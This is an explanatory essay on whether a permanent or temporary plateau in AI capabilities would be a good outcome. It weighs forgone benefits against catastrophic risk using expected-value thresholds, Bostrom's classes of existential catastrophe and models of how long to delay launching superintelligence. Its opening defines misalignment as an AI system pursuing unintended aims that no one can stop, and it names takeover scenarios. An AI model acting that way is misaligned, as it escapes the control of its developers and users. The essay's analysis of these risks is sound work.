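# Would an AI plateau be a good outcome? Forgone benefits against reduced catastrophic risk

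## What a plateau world is and what it is compared with

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become far more capable over the past fifteen years, mainly because developers have trained ever larger models on more data with more computing power. A plateau world is a future in which AI capabilities level off for decades or permanently. They remain well below transformative AI, which would change the economy and science at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and well below superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. People in a plateau world continue to use the systems they had when progress stopped, apply them in new trades and make them cheaper.

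A plateau world forgoes the benefits people hope for from superintelligence, such as cures for most diseases and much faster economic growth. It also avoids much of what people fear. One fear is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, and perhaps no one can stop it. Another is that whoever controls the strongest systems will use them to gain lasting, unaccountable power over a state or the world. Writers on AI disagree about whether this is a good exchange, partly because they have different plateaus in mind or compare the plateau with different things.

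### Where the idea comes from

The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak named the scenario "AI-Fizzle" in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023). In their version, AI progress stalls fairly soon. AI takes over some jobs and raises productivity, but nobody would call the twenty-first century the century of AI. They compare it to nuclear power, which excited people at first but whose potential is still mostly unrealised decades later. They expect AI's effect on society to be "limited for both good and bad".

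A plateau rules out their other four worlds for as long as it lasts. In "Futurama", AI matches past technological revolutions and does mostly good. "AI-Dystopia" has the same technology, but it brings mass surveillance and job losses and enriches a tiny elite. In "Singularia", superintelligent AIs treat humans kindly, and in "Paperclipalypse" they wipe humans out. Aaronson and Barak allow that humanity could move from one world to another over time. The web forum LessWrong defines *AI-Fizzle* more strictly in its glossary, to cover only futures in which people never create transformative AI.

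Official bodies now use a similar scenario for planning. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), describes four paths, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They still make things up, need a person to supply context and check the work, and cannot reliably learn new skills on the job. Businesses keep adopting them and building applications on them. The historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag climbs steeply near the sound barrier.

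Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four paths and judge the evidence too weak to rule any of them out. But they give reasons to doubt a complete stall, because some new algorithms will probably arrive before 2030 and larger training runs will probably still bring some improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of AI's capabilities and risks, includes the same four scenarios. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a scenario called "Plateau", in which AI settles into useful but narrow applications and competition shifts to smaller, cheaper models.

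### Three ways progress could stop

Most people think of a technical stall as the cause of a plateau. Developers have relied on the observation that models improve predictably as their size, data and computing power grow, but this pattern is not guaranteed to hold at larger scales. More recent gains come from rewarding models for correct reasoning on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. Hobbs and colleagues point out that these gains may not carry over to fields where answers are hard to check. If both methods stop producing gains and no new method replaces them, progress stops even if everyone wants it to continue.

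A chosen halt is different, because governments or the public stop development that could have continued. Aaronson and Barak note that many people blame politics more than engineering for nuclear power's disappointing record, and ask whether AI could "fizzle by political fiat". The best-known proposal for such a halt comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes their plan as a global ban, enforced by nations, on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

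The remaining cause is very slow adoption. If customers are slow to buy, investors may stop paying for training runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a leading run already costs about $500 million in computing alone, and projections for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion. Adoption speeds vary widely. Coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, whereas medical systems that diagnose as well as doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training.

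Slow adoption without a fall in investment is a borderline case, but it does not count as a plateau world here. Hospitals and schools might use little AI while laboratories kept building stronger systems. Patients and pupils would then get at most the benefits they would get in a plateau world, and the world would still face the dangers of the most advanced systems.

How good a plateau would be also depends on its cause. A technical stall needs no enforcement, but nobody decides when it ends. A chosen halt can in principle end when people judge it safe to go on, but until then somebody has to police laboratories and data centres worldwide, which risks a dangerous concentration of power.

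### How long it lasts and where it sets in

A temporary plateau delays advanced AI, while a permanent one means humanity never gets it. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, expects any plateau to be temporary, whether its cause is technical or economic. Computing power and algorithms would keep getting cheaper and more efficient, which would eventually make further development profitable again. His argument applies less to a ban, since a government can keep a profitable technology banned. But Bostrom thinks that even Yudkowsky and Soares, whose proposed treaty has no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. So although much of the philosophical argument is about a permanent plateau, few of the people best known for wanting to stop AI development advocate one outright.

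The level at which AI plateaus matters as much as how long the plateau lasts. A world stuck with the systems of 2023 would have chatbots that draft text and answer questions with frequent errors, while one stuck with the systems of late 2026 would have agents that carry out long pieces of software work with little supervision. The later systems would be more useful to both drug researchers and criminals. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, reports a finding by the AI company Anthropic that systems had crossed thresholds in 2025 beyond which they substantially increase the risk of severe misuse. If the systems of some year could transform the economy merely by spreading through it, a halt in that year would come too late to produce a plateau world.

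Two worlds with equally capable AI can differ in how dangerous they are. The Government Office for Science drew up two scenarios in which progress slows after 2028, and gave both the lowest capability score, 1 out of 5. In "Slow Burn", defences mostly keep pace with attacks, and the security score is 4. In "Open Frontier", freely downloadable models have nearly caught up with the best commercial ones, attackers generally outpace defenders, and the security score is 2. Neither scenario is a strict plateau, because a capability score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

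No plateau was under way in 2026. The Government Office for Science reported in June, using measurements by the evaluation organisation METR, that the length of software tasks leading models could complete about half the time had risen from roughly 4 minutes of work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The stalled path of Hobbs and colleagues limits such tasks to about 4 hours in 2030, so by this measure AI had already passed that ceiling in the month they published it. The measure covers only one kind of work at partial reliability, but it is enough to show that a plateau has to be valued as a hypothetical.

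### The comparison

The natural mistake is to set a plateau beside a future in which advanced AI has gone well, or beside one in which it has gone badly. Nobody can choose either of those directly. What people can choose, if they can choose at all, is to attempt the transition to superintelligence, which may succeed or fail. A plateau is therefore better when

V(P) > (1 − p) × V(S) + p × V(C)

Here V(P) is the value of the plateau, V(S) the value of a successful transition, V(C) the value of a catastrophe, and p the chance that the attempt ends in catastrophe. The right-hand side is an ordinary average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is. Rearranging gives the chance of catastrophe above which the plateau wins:

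p > (V(S) − V(P)) / (V(S) − V(C))

The fraction on the right is the tolerable-risk threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe is worth 0 and a success 100. If the plateau is worth 40, it beats the gamble only when p, the chance of catastrophe, is above 60%. If the plateau is worth 95, p only has to exceed 5%, and if it is worth 1, p has to exceed 99%. Two people can therefore agree about the danger of AI and still disagree about the plateau, because they place its value at different points between catastrophe and success.

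People dispute every term. For V(P), they disagree about how much good existing kinds of AI would do once they had spread everywhere, and about how many other dangers the world would still face. Bostrom argues that forgoing superintelligence is no "risk-free baseline", because people would keep dying of disease and old age, and powerful technologies other than AI would keep arriving. V(P) is therefore an average over plateaus that turn out well and plateaus that end in some other disaster.

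V(S) depends on what superintelligence could deliver, how widely people would share in it, and whether its value includes the lives of people not yet born. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, V(C) is zero in simple models. A permanent tyranny might be worse than extinction, and a disaster that left survivors able to rebuild might be much better.

Yudkowsky and Soares put p, the probability of catastrophe, close to 1, while other opponents of development think even a one-in-ten chance would be intolerable. Estimates of p will be higher if catastrophe includes a lasting seizure of power by a small group as well as extinction. The probability can also fall over time if research makes AI safer.

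The formula omits middling results such as Futurama and AI-Dystopia, where AI transforms society without becoming superintelligent, and it assumes the plateau is permanent. With the same invented values and a 20% chance of catastrophe today, the gamble is worth 80 and beats a permanent plateau worth 40. But the result changes if the plateau lasts only thirty years, safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe to 5% in that time, and an unrelated disaster has a 3% chance of ending civilisation during the wait. Waiting is then worth about 92 (0.97 × 0.95 × 100), not counting the value of the thirty years themselves, so it beats gambling now. This calculation assumes that a success in thirty years is worth as much as a success now, which is false for anyone who dies in between.

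### Two kinds of risk

The 20% and the 3% in that example are different kinds of risk. Transition risk is the one-off danger of creating superintelligence. It is like the danger of crossing a busy road, which does not grow if you wait longer on the kerb. State risk is danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition, just as a family living on a flood plain is more likely to have their house ruined the longer they stay. The forum essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* traces the distinction to *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom calls the one-off kind "step risk"; "transition risk" is the philosopher Toby Ord's term.

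A plateau avoids or postpones the transition risk and prolongs the state risk. Bostrom compares this to the choice of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. The operation may kill him at once. Waiting for a better surgeon may be wise, but a small daily risk adds up while he waits. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom also cites, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe transition by a larger proportion than that year's background danger. If the background danger is 0.5% a year and the chance of a safe transition is now 80%, another year of waiting has to raise that chance above roughly 80.4%.

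### Two views of who counts

The values in the inequality also depend on whose lives are counted. On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, a couple who decide against a third child deprive nobody, because that child never exists to be worse off. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist. A town of two thousand happy people is then better than a town of one thousand equally happy people.

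On the person-affecting view, a thirty-year delay is very bad, because many of the people who count will die during it. On the total view, the same delay may matter very little compared with the generations that could follow, but a catastrophe or a permanent plateau could mean losing nearly everything. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only the person-affecting view and leaves the total view for later work.

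### Four views of the exchange

These choices about duration, risk and whose lives count lead to four positions.

- A permanent plateau is itself an existential catastrophe (Bostrom's category for it is "plateauing"), because humanity would lose most of what its future could have held.
- A plateau costs people alive today their lives, because superintelligence might have cured the diseases and the ageing that will otherwise kill them.
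- A plateau is a good outcome, because existing kinds of AI still have a great deal of good to do and the world avoids a gamble it could lose.
- A plateau is good only if it ends, because its worth lies in the time it gives people to make the transition safer.

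## The case that a permanent plateau is an existential catastrophe

The idea that a comfortable plateau could belong in the same category as extinction predates the current debate over AI. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth's intelligent life prematurely or to permanently destroy most of its potential. A permanent plateau falls under the second part of this definition, which does not require anyone to die.

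### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes by whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity, his term for productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation could send self-replicating probes to other stars, redesign human biology and build conscious, superintelligent machines. It need not do these things, as long as it is able to do them quickly.

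| Class | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity but wastes most of its promise, and nobody can put this right |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good |

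Permanent stagnation includes a collapse without recovery, an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding, and what Bostrom calls plateauing, in which progress flattens out, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below technological maturity. His example is closer to a deliberate halt than a technical stall: a stable world regime blocks new technology, perhaps using surveillance and control of brain chemistry to make its overthrow impossible. In 2013 he thought rapid technological change made plateauing look less imminent.

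He ranks disasters by how many people they affect and how badly. An existential catastrophe affects nearly all future generations, and its severity is "crushing", which he defines as death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. A permanent plateau would clearly affect all future generations, but its severity is less obvious, because people under a plateau could live as well as people do now. They would be badly off only compared with what their descendants might have had, so the argument depends on how much that would have been.

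### How many lives are at stake

Bostrom starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest gap between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was far bigger, because only extinction would end a history that could last another billion years.

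Bostrom then estimates how much would be lost. He assumes a simple form of the total view, in which two similar worthwhile lives count for twice as much as one, regardless of when they are lived. If a billion people can live on Earth at any time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, or ten thousand trillion.

That figure shows how bad extinction would be, but it is only weak evidence against a plateau, because a plateau world that lasted a billion years could contain all 10¹⁶ of those lives. Bostrom adds that progress could make those lives considerably better, but judged only by the number of lives, a plateau is much closer to success than to extinction.

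Many more people could live if humanity left Earth. Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10³² lives of a century each, assuming that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people can live for a billion years. If most future minds ran on computers, his lower estimate is 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. A billion-year plateau on Earth would contain one life for every 10¹⁶ in the biological estimate, and a still smaller share of the possible lives if computers can host minds.

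Parfit's comparison can also be applied to success, a permanent plateau and extinction. If the estimates for space are roughly right and only the number of lives counts, nearly all the loss comes from ending up at the plateau instead of success, and extinction adds very little to it by comparison. People who find this absurd usually reject one of the assumptions about value.

### Why a long delay costs little and a permanent one nearly everything

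The same numbers seem at first to make any delay terrible. Bostrom had calculated the loss ten years earlier in "Astronomical Waste", a paper whose conclusion is the main target of *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought. He took the local supercluster of galaxies to contain 10¹³ stars and supposed that each could support ten billion people. Each century of delay in settling them would then mean the loss of 10²³ potential lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

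Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay people could realistically cause is a tiny part of that. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, and that utilitarians should therefore put safety far ahead of speed.

A short calculation shows why. Let T be the usable length of the future, D the length of a delay, P the chance of success without the delay and Δ the amount by which the delay raises that chance. Going ahead now is worth P × T. Waiting is worth (P + Δ) × (T − D), if the years of waiting count for nothing. Waiting is therefore better when

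Δ > P × D / (T − D)

The table shows how much safety must increase to offset various delays when T is a billion years and P is close to 1. If P is lower, the required increase is even smaller.

| Length of plateau | Share of the future lost | Gain in safety that repays it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 years | 3 parts in 100 million | 0.000003 percentage points |
| 1,000 years | 1 part in a million | 0.0001 percentage points |
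| 1 million years | 1 part in a thousand | 0.1 percentage points |
| 10 million years | 1 part in a hundred | 1 percentage point |
| Permanent | Nearly all | No gain is large enough |

Someone who holds the total view should therefore accept a thousand-year plateau if it makes the eventual transition even slightly safer, but should regard a permanent plateau as a disaster because the transition would never happen.

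It is hard to show that a plateau would be permanent, though. Bostrom argues that the longer a plateau lasts, the more likely it is to end, either in technological maturity or in collapse and perhaps extinction. In practice, a "permanent" plateau is one that ends in collapse. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which could burn less fuel and hover for a while but would crash when the fuel ran out. Hovering looks more sustainable than climbing, but the rocket is safe only if it reaches space.

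The billion years is also an assumption. In the podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad discusses what happens to such estimates when people ignore background risk. If civilisation faces a constant 0.1% chance of destruction each century, it can expect to last about 100,000 years, and a thousand-year plateau takes up about 1% of the future instead of a millionth. This greatly weakens both the case for patience and the claim that a permanent plateau forgoes billions of years.

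Bostrom replies that danger should fall sharply after technological maturity. Once people had settled many planets, no disaster on one of them could kill everyone. Few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and a superintelligent civilisation would be better at foreseeing threats. This is plausible for accidents, but less so for conflict between the settlers. If he is right, lasting safety is one of the benefits that a permanent plateau would prevent.

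### Whether an AI plateau stops everything else

Bostrom's plateau is a halt in technological progress as a whole, whereas the AI debate concerns a plateau in AI. His argument applies to an AI plateau only if humanity cannot reach technological maturity without much better AI.

If superintelligent machines are feasible, the premise is true by definition, because a mature civilisation can build them and a world with a permanent plateau never can. But this follows only from the meaning of "mature" and doesn't show how much value would be lost. Most of that value is in the lives people could have had beyond Earth, and it is an open question whether they could get there with the AI of the 2020s.

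There are practical reasons to doubt it. Human instructions would take years to reach probes sent to other stars, and the probes would have to repair and copy themselves without help. Making other planets habitable, or keeping people alive between the stars, involves research that might take unaided scientists thousands of years.

By Bostrom's own reckoning, however, a delay of thousands of years hardly matters, since he calls even several million years a "brief" delay. Suppose that AI never improves and that human scientists need a million years to do what superintelligence could have done in a century. By the arithmetic above, humanity loses a thousandth of the future, which is not an existential catastrophe. A permanent plateau in AI would be an existential catastrophe only if it made settlement impossible, or if humanity were likely to destroy itself during the delay.

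The more serious worry is that humanity could go extinct while progressing more slowly without further AI advances. Over a million years, even a 0.01% chance of extinction per century leaves a 37% chance of survival. Bostrom thinks that natural disasters are extremely unlikely to end humanity in any given century, and that most of the risk comes from what people invent. On the total view, how bad a permanent AI plateau would be therefore depends heavily on how dangerous other technologies are.

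### How much of the value comes from size

Valuing a plateau at "one part in 10¹⁶" of success commits people to certain choices between gambles. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define one future as more than twice as good as another if a coin toss between it and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. This is the same test as the tolerable-risk threshold. By this standard, anyone who values a plateau at a trillionth of success should swap a secure plateau for a slightly better than one-in-a-trillion chance of success, with extinction otherwise.

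Few people would make that swap. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people who have ended war and environmental destruction. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the same example and reports the ordinary intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giving up this world for a 0.1% chance of reaching it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Taken at face value, this intuition implies that the common-sense utopia has at least a thousandth of the value of the best possible future. A real plateau would be much less pleasant, since a good deal of today's disease and poverty would remain, but a thousandth is still far more than one part in 10¹⁶.

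Moorhouse and MacAskill think the intuition is probably wrong. They argue that a galaxy of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than a future confined to one solar system, and that the people in the smaller future might never notice the loss, because a larger population would not make their own lives better. This is probably the best defence of Bostrom's ranking, because it explains how a world could seem fine to everyone in it and still fall far short.

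Better lives alone would not justify ranking a plateau just above extinction. That ranking depends on the vast number of future lives. *Beyond Existential Risk* asks readers to choose between a guarantee of ten years as good as their best experiences so far and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. If the guarantee seems better, or even if the choice is unclear, the best possible experiences are probably not thousands of times better than the best ones people have now. The article treats this as weak evidence, since humans did not evolve to be happy and the real peaks may be beyond imagining. But if humanity stays on Earth in either case, and mature technology makes lives ten times as valuable as plateau lives, a plateau keeps a tenth of the value of success and is better than a gamble with more than a 90% chance of extinction.

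People can reject the argument from large numbers by holding that value has an upper limit. Each additional happy person then adds less value as the population grows, and a single thriving planet might already be close to the limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this view has two serious problems. First, it makes the value of helping someone today depend on how many happy people lived in ancient societies or live on alien planets, which seems absurd. Second, if those populations are already huge, humanity can change the overall number of happy people by only a small fraction. Within that small range, value rises almost in proportion to the number of people added, so the view recommends much the same as the total view.

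Even if goodness has a limit, it is hard to believe that badness does too, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. With some 10²² star systems in reach, even a minuscule chance that someone fills them with suffering would then outweigh everything good that humanity could achieve. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats this as an objection to views that limit goodness, because it makes human survival look bad on average. Anyone who accepts the reasoning has a motive to welcome a permanent plateau on Earth, where the worst outcomes would be far smaller.

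Moorhouse and MacAskill describe many ways in which a rich and advanced civilisation could lose most of its value, for example by mistreating huge numbers of conscious digital beings or by letting a few people seize the resources of space. The value of success, V(S), should therefore be an average that includes these disappointing futures, not the value of the best future imaginable. On the total view, this changes little if the lives are good, because 1% of 10³² lives is still 10³⁰, but it matters a great deal if many of the lives would be bad.

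A future that achieves only a tiny fraction of the best possible value can still contain a lot of good. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that describing a world as worth a hundred-thousandth of the ideal can make it sound "barren" or "hollow". Today's world with all its harm and pain removed might be worth no more than that.

### When tiny chances take over

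Bostrom's figures are so large that the expected value can remain enormous at almost any probability. He calculates that if there is even a 1% chance that his highest estimate is correct, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than saving a billion lives. Now consider a choice between a plateau that secures a billion years on Earth, with 10¹⁶ lives, and a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁵ of 10³² lives and extinction otherwise. By the same reasoning, humanity should take the gamble because it has ten times the expected number of lives, even though it would almost certainly end in extinction.

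Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that very small chances and infinite values raise unresolved problems for theories that add up well-being, but he sets them aside. An upper limit on value would remove the problem, but it would have the drawbacks already described.

A defender can reply that the real choice does not involve tiny probabilities. Someone who gives the transition an even chance, and thinks success would be only ten times as good as a plateau, has reason to attempt it, because half of ten is more than one. This reply works for people with moderate estimates of the danger, but not against Yudkowsky and Soares, who put the chance of catastrophe close to 1. At a 99% chance of catastrophe, success has to be more than a hundred times as good as a plateau to justify the attempt. Many people will reach a ratio that high only if they include the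 value of settling other star systems.

### What the label settles

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* explains that he includes the potential of humanity's descendants and does not intend to leave out animals or the environment. A plateau seems to fit this definition easily. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* wrote that the term normally covers getting stuck without further progress, even if billions of people have good lives.

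Whether a permanent plateau destroys humanity's potential depends on what "potential" means. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers three meanings. If it means the best future that is still possible, almost nothing destroys it. Her example is a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown, which makes the best future very unlikely but still possible. A plateau with a small chance of a later breakthrough is similar. If potential means what humanity could expect if it acted as well as possible, a plateau caused by a ban might destroy none of it, since people could always lift the ban, while one caused by a technical stall might destroy nearly all of it. Greaves rejects this meaning too, because many catastrophes are catastrophic because people will not act well. She concludes that potential should mean expected value, which is the average value of possible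 futures weighted by their probability.

Whether a plateau counts as an existential catastrophe therefore depends on what was likely beforehand. Suppose humanity will end up with either a success worth 100 or a permanent plateau worth 1, on a scale where extinction is worth 0. If success has an even chance, the future is worth 50.5 on average, and falling into the plateau destroys 98% of that. If success has only one chance in a thousand, the future is worth about 1.1, and the plateau destroys only about 9%, because it is more or less what people should have expected. Greaves makes a similar point about space settlement. If humanity never settles space, there may be no event to call a catastrophe, although a specific event that made settlement much less likely could still be one. A treaty that permanently banned AI would be such an event, but there might be none if technical progress slowly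 faded.

Bostrom defines extinction and permanent stagnation in purely descriptive terms, and he notes that it is no "conceptual truth" that existential catastrophes are bad. One could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. A permanent plateau that saved humanity from certain extinction would therefore be beneficial, even though it would still be an existential catastrophe.

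Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Since a permanent plateau counts as an existential catastrophe, even a 1% chance of a successful transition is better under this rule than a guaranteed plateau, however pleasant. Bostrom offers maxipok as a rule of thumb with exceptions, and a commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* defends it as a useful heuristic even if its strong form is false.

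*Beyond Existential Risk* shows how such a rule can mislead. Suppose that a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from engineered diseases but would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the government, although the future is worth 95% of its potential with it and 99% on average without it. The rule works only if nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best, and Bostrom himself has said that the concept is less useful when futures vary continuously in value. A plateau may well fall between those extremes. Treating it like extinction requires showing that its value is close to zero, which depends on the disputed numbers for space.

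The comparison also changes if some catastrophes are worse than extinction. Bostrom mentions futures worse than death but sets them aside. Suppose that success is worth 100, a permanent plateau is worth almost nothing by comparison, and a failed transition leads to a lasting tyranny worth −100. The threshold from the opening comparison is then 100 divided by 200, so the plateau is better once the chance of failure exceeds 50%. If failure instead meant extinction, valued at 0, the chance of failure would have to be almost 100% for the plateau to be better.

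## The case that a plateau costs people alive today their lives

This objection to a plateau concerns people alive today, whereas the argument from the long-term future depends on people who may never be born. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from disease and old age. If superintelligence could cure those diseases and reverse ageing, many people who die during a plateau could otherwise have lived for centuries.

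In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people alive today and asks what would give them the longest and best lives. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since ordinary causes will kill almost everyone now alive within decades. Some opponents of AI development compare it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to surgery for a heart patient, who also faces death if nothing is done.

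The comparison works for one person's prospects but less well for humanity's. When a patient dies in surgery, their family and friends survive, but a failed attempt at superintelligence could kill them too.

### How much risk a longer life is worth

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, which is the choice between the gamble and a permanent plateau. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he supposes that new treatments keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, or about 0.07%. People then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching gives living people more good years on average when

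x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

In this formula, x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. With a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate. If quality stays the same, the fraction is therefore remaining life expectancy under a plateau divided by remaining life expectancy after a success. This is the same tolerable-risk threshold as before, with value measured in years of life and extinction assigned a value of zero.

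| Years left under a plateau | Years left after a success | Tolerable risk, same quality of life | Tolerable risk, life twice as good after a success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 50 | 60 | 17% | 58% |

The 97% figure has drawn most of the attention. Forty years is about 3% of 1,400, so launching raises average life expectancy unless the chance of extinction is above 97%. At a 90% chance of extinction, people would have 140 years left on average, but nobody should expect to live for 140 years, because everyone either dies immediately (a 90% chance) or lives for 1,400 years (a 10% chance).

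The threshold falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing is too hard to reverse. If existing kinds of AI and ordinary medical research would have added ten of those years anyway, it falls to 17%. The argument therefore depends on the assumptions that superintelligence would defeat ageing and that a plateau world would not. If people would live just as long in a plateau world, only a better quality of life would justify any risk.

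The risk x covers only extinction. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction. But the chance of a tyranny worse than extinction would lower the tolerable risk.

### How long to wait

People could also wait for a while and launch later. In Bostrom's next model, the chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and safety research cuts it by a fixed proportion g every year, while people continue to die at the usual rate. The wait that maximises average life expectancy is

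t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where t* is the wait in years, ln is the natural logarithm, and r equals −ln(1 − g), the continuous version of the yearly improvement. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

Suppose research cuts the risk by 10% a year, so that r is about 0.105. With m₀ at 0.025 and m₁ at 0.0007, the ratio (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁) is about 5.37. Multiplying this ratio by the initial risk, taking the natural logarithm and dividing by r gives the best wait, which is about 0.7 years if the initial risk is 20% and about 9.4 years if it is 50%.

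The same formula implies launching as soon as the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is 19% in this example. Above that level, another year of research saves more years of life on average than ordinary deaths take away, and below it the research saves fewer. The initial risk matters only because it determines how long the risk takes to fall to that level.

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
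| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

If safety research advances at a moderate pace, it can be worth waiting a decade or two before launching advanced AI. A long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast, and if research is very slow, a long wait is worthwhile only when the risk of catastrophe is extremely high. If that risk starts above 97% and research makes no progress, people should never launch the AI.

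One critic worried that people would repeat the calculation every year and postpone the launch indefinitely. In this model the wait does end, because the risk is lower and the remaining wait is shorter each time they repeat the calculation.

A more serious problem is that the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, but 62 million deaths among eight billion people is about 0.8%. The 2.5% follows from an average of 40 years left to live and a steady death rate, but most people are young or middle-aged and will die towards the end of that time. The rule for when to launch depends on the current death rate. At 1% a year, which allows for some ageing among people now alive, the best wait rises from 0.7 years to about 9 if the initial risk is 20%, and from 9.4 to about 17 if it is 50%.

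This correction doesn't change the 97% threshold, which depends on how many years people have left in total. The calculation is therefore a better argument against a permanent plateau than against one lasting ten or twenty years.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then drops the assumption that every year of life is equally valuable. The table applies his formulas to safety research that cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

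| Assumption | Tolerable risk compared with a permanent plateau | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All years count equally | 97% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life is twice as good after a success | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years add less as life gets longer | 61% | About 1 year | About 8.4 years |

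Discounting makes the biggest difference to the case against a permanent plateau. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years at full value, which is less than twice the 18 or so that people's current life expectancy of 40 years is worth. Economists often discount future benefits, but it is unclear why people should care less about later years of their own lives. Someone who rejects this impatience should ignore the 44% figure.

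Launching becomes more attractive the better life would be after a success. But people have to survive to enjoy that life, so if the risk starts at 50%, waiting about 3.6 years is still worthwhile however good life would be. Impatience can shorten the wait if life would be much better afterwards, because impatient people want that improvement sooner.

The last row allows for caution, since most people would refuse to toss a coin for either twice as many remaining years or immediate death. Bostrom uses a formula from health economics in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power 0.74, so twice as many years are worth only 1.67 times as much. This lengthens the wait by a year or two. Even with all these changes, launching is better than a permanent plateau unless the chance of extinction exceeds 61%.

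### Why the timing of a pause matters

Bostrom doubts that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Until developers can build superintelligence, researchers must work with weaker systems that may differ from it in important ways. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He assumes progress would then be very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, slower for several years, and very slow after that.

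In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A plateau stops development much too early for this plan, and people continue to die while researchers study systems that may not teach them what they need to know.

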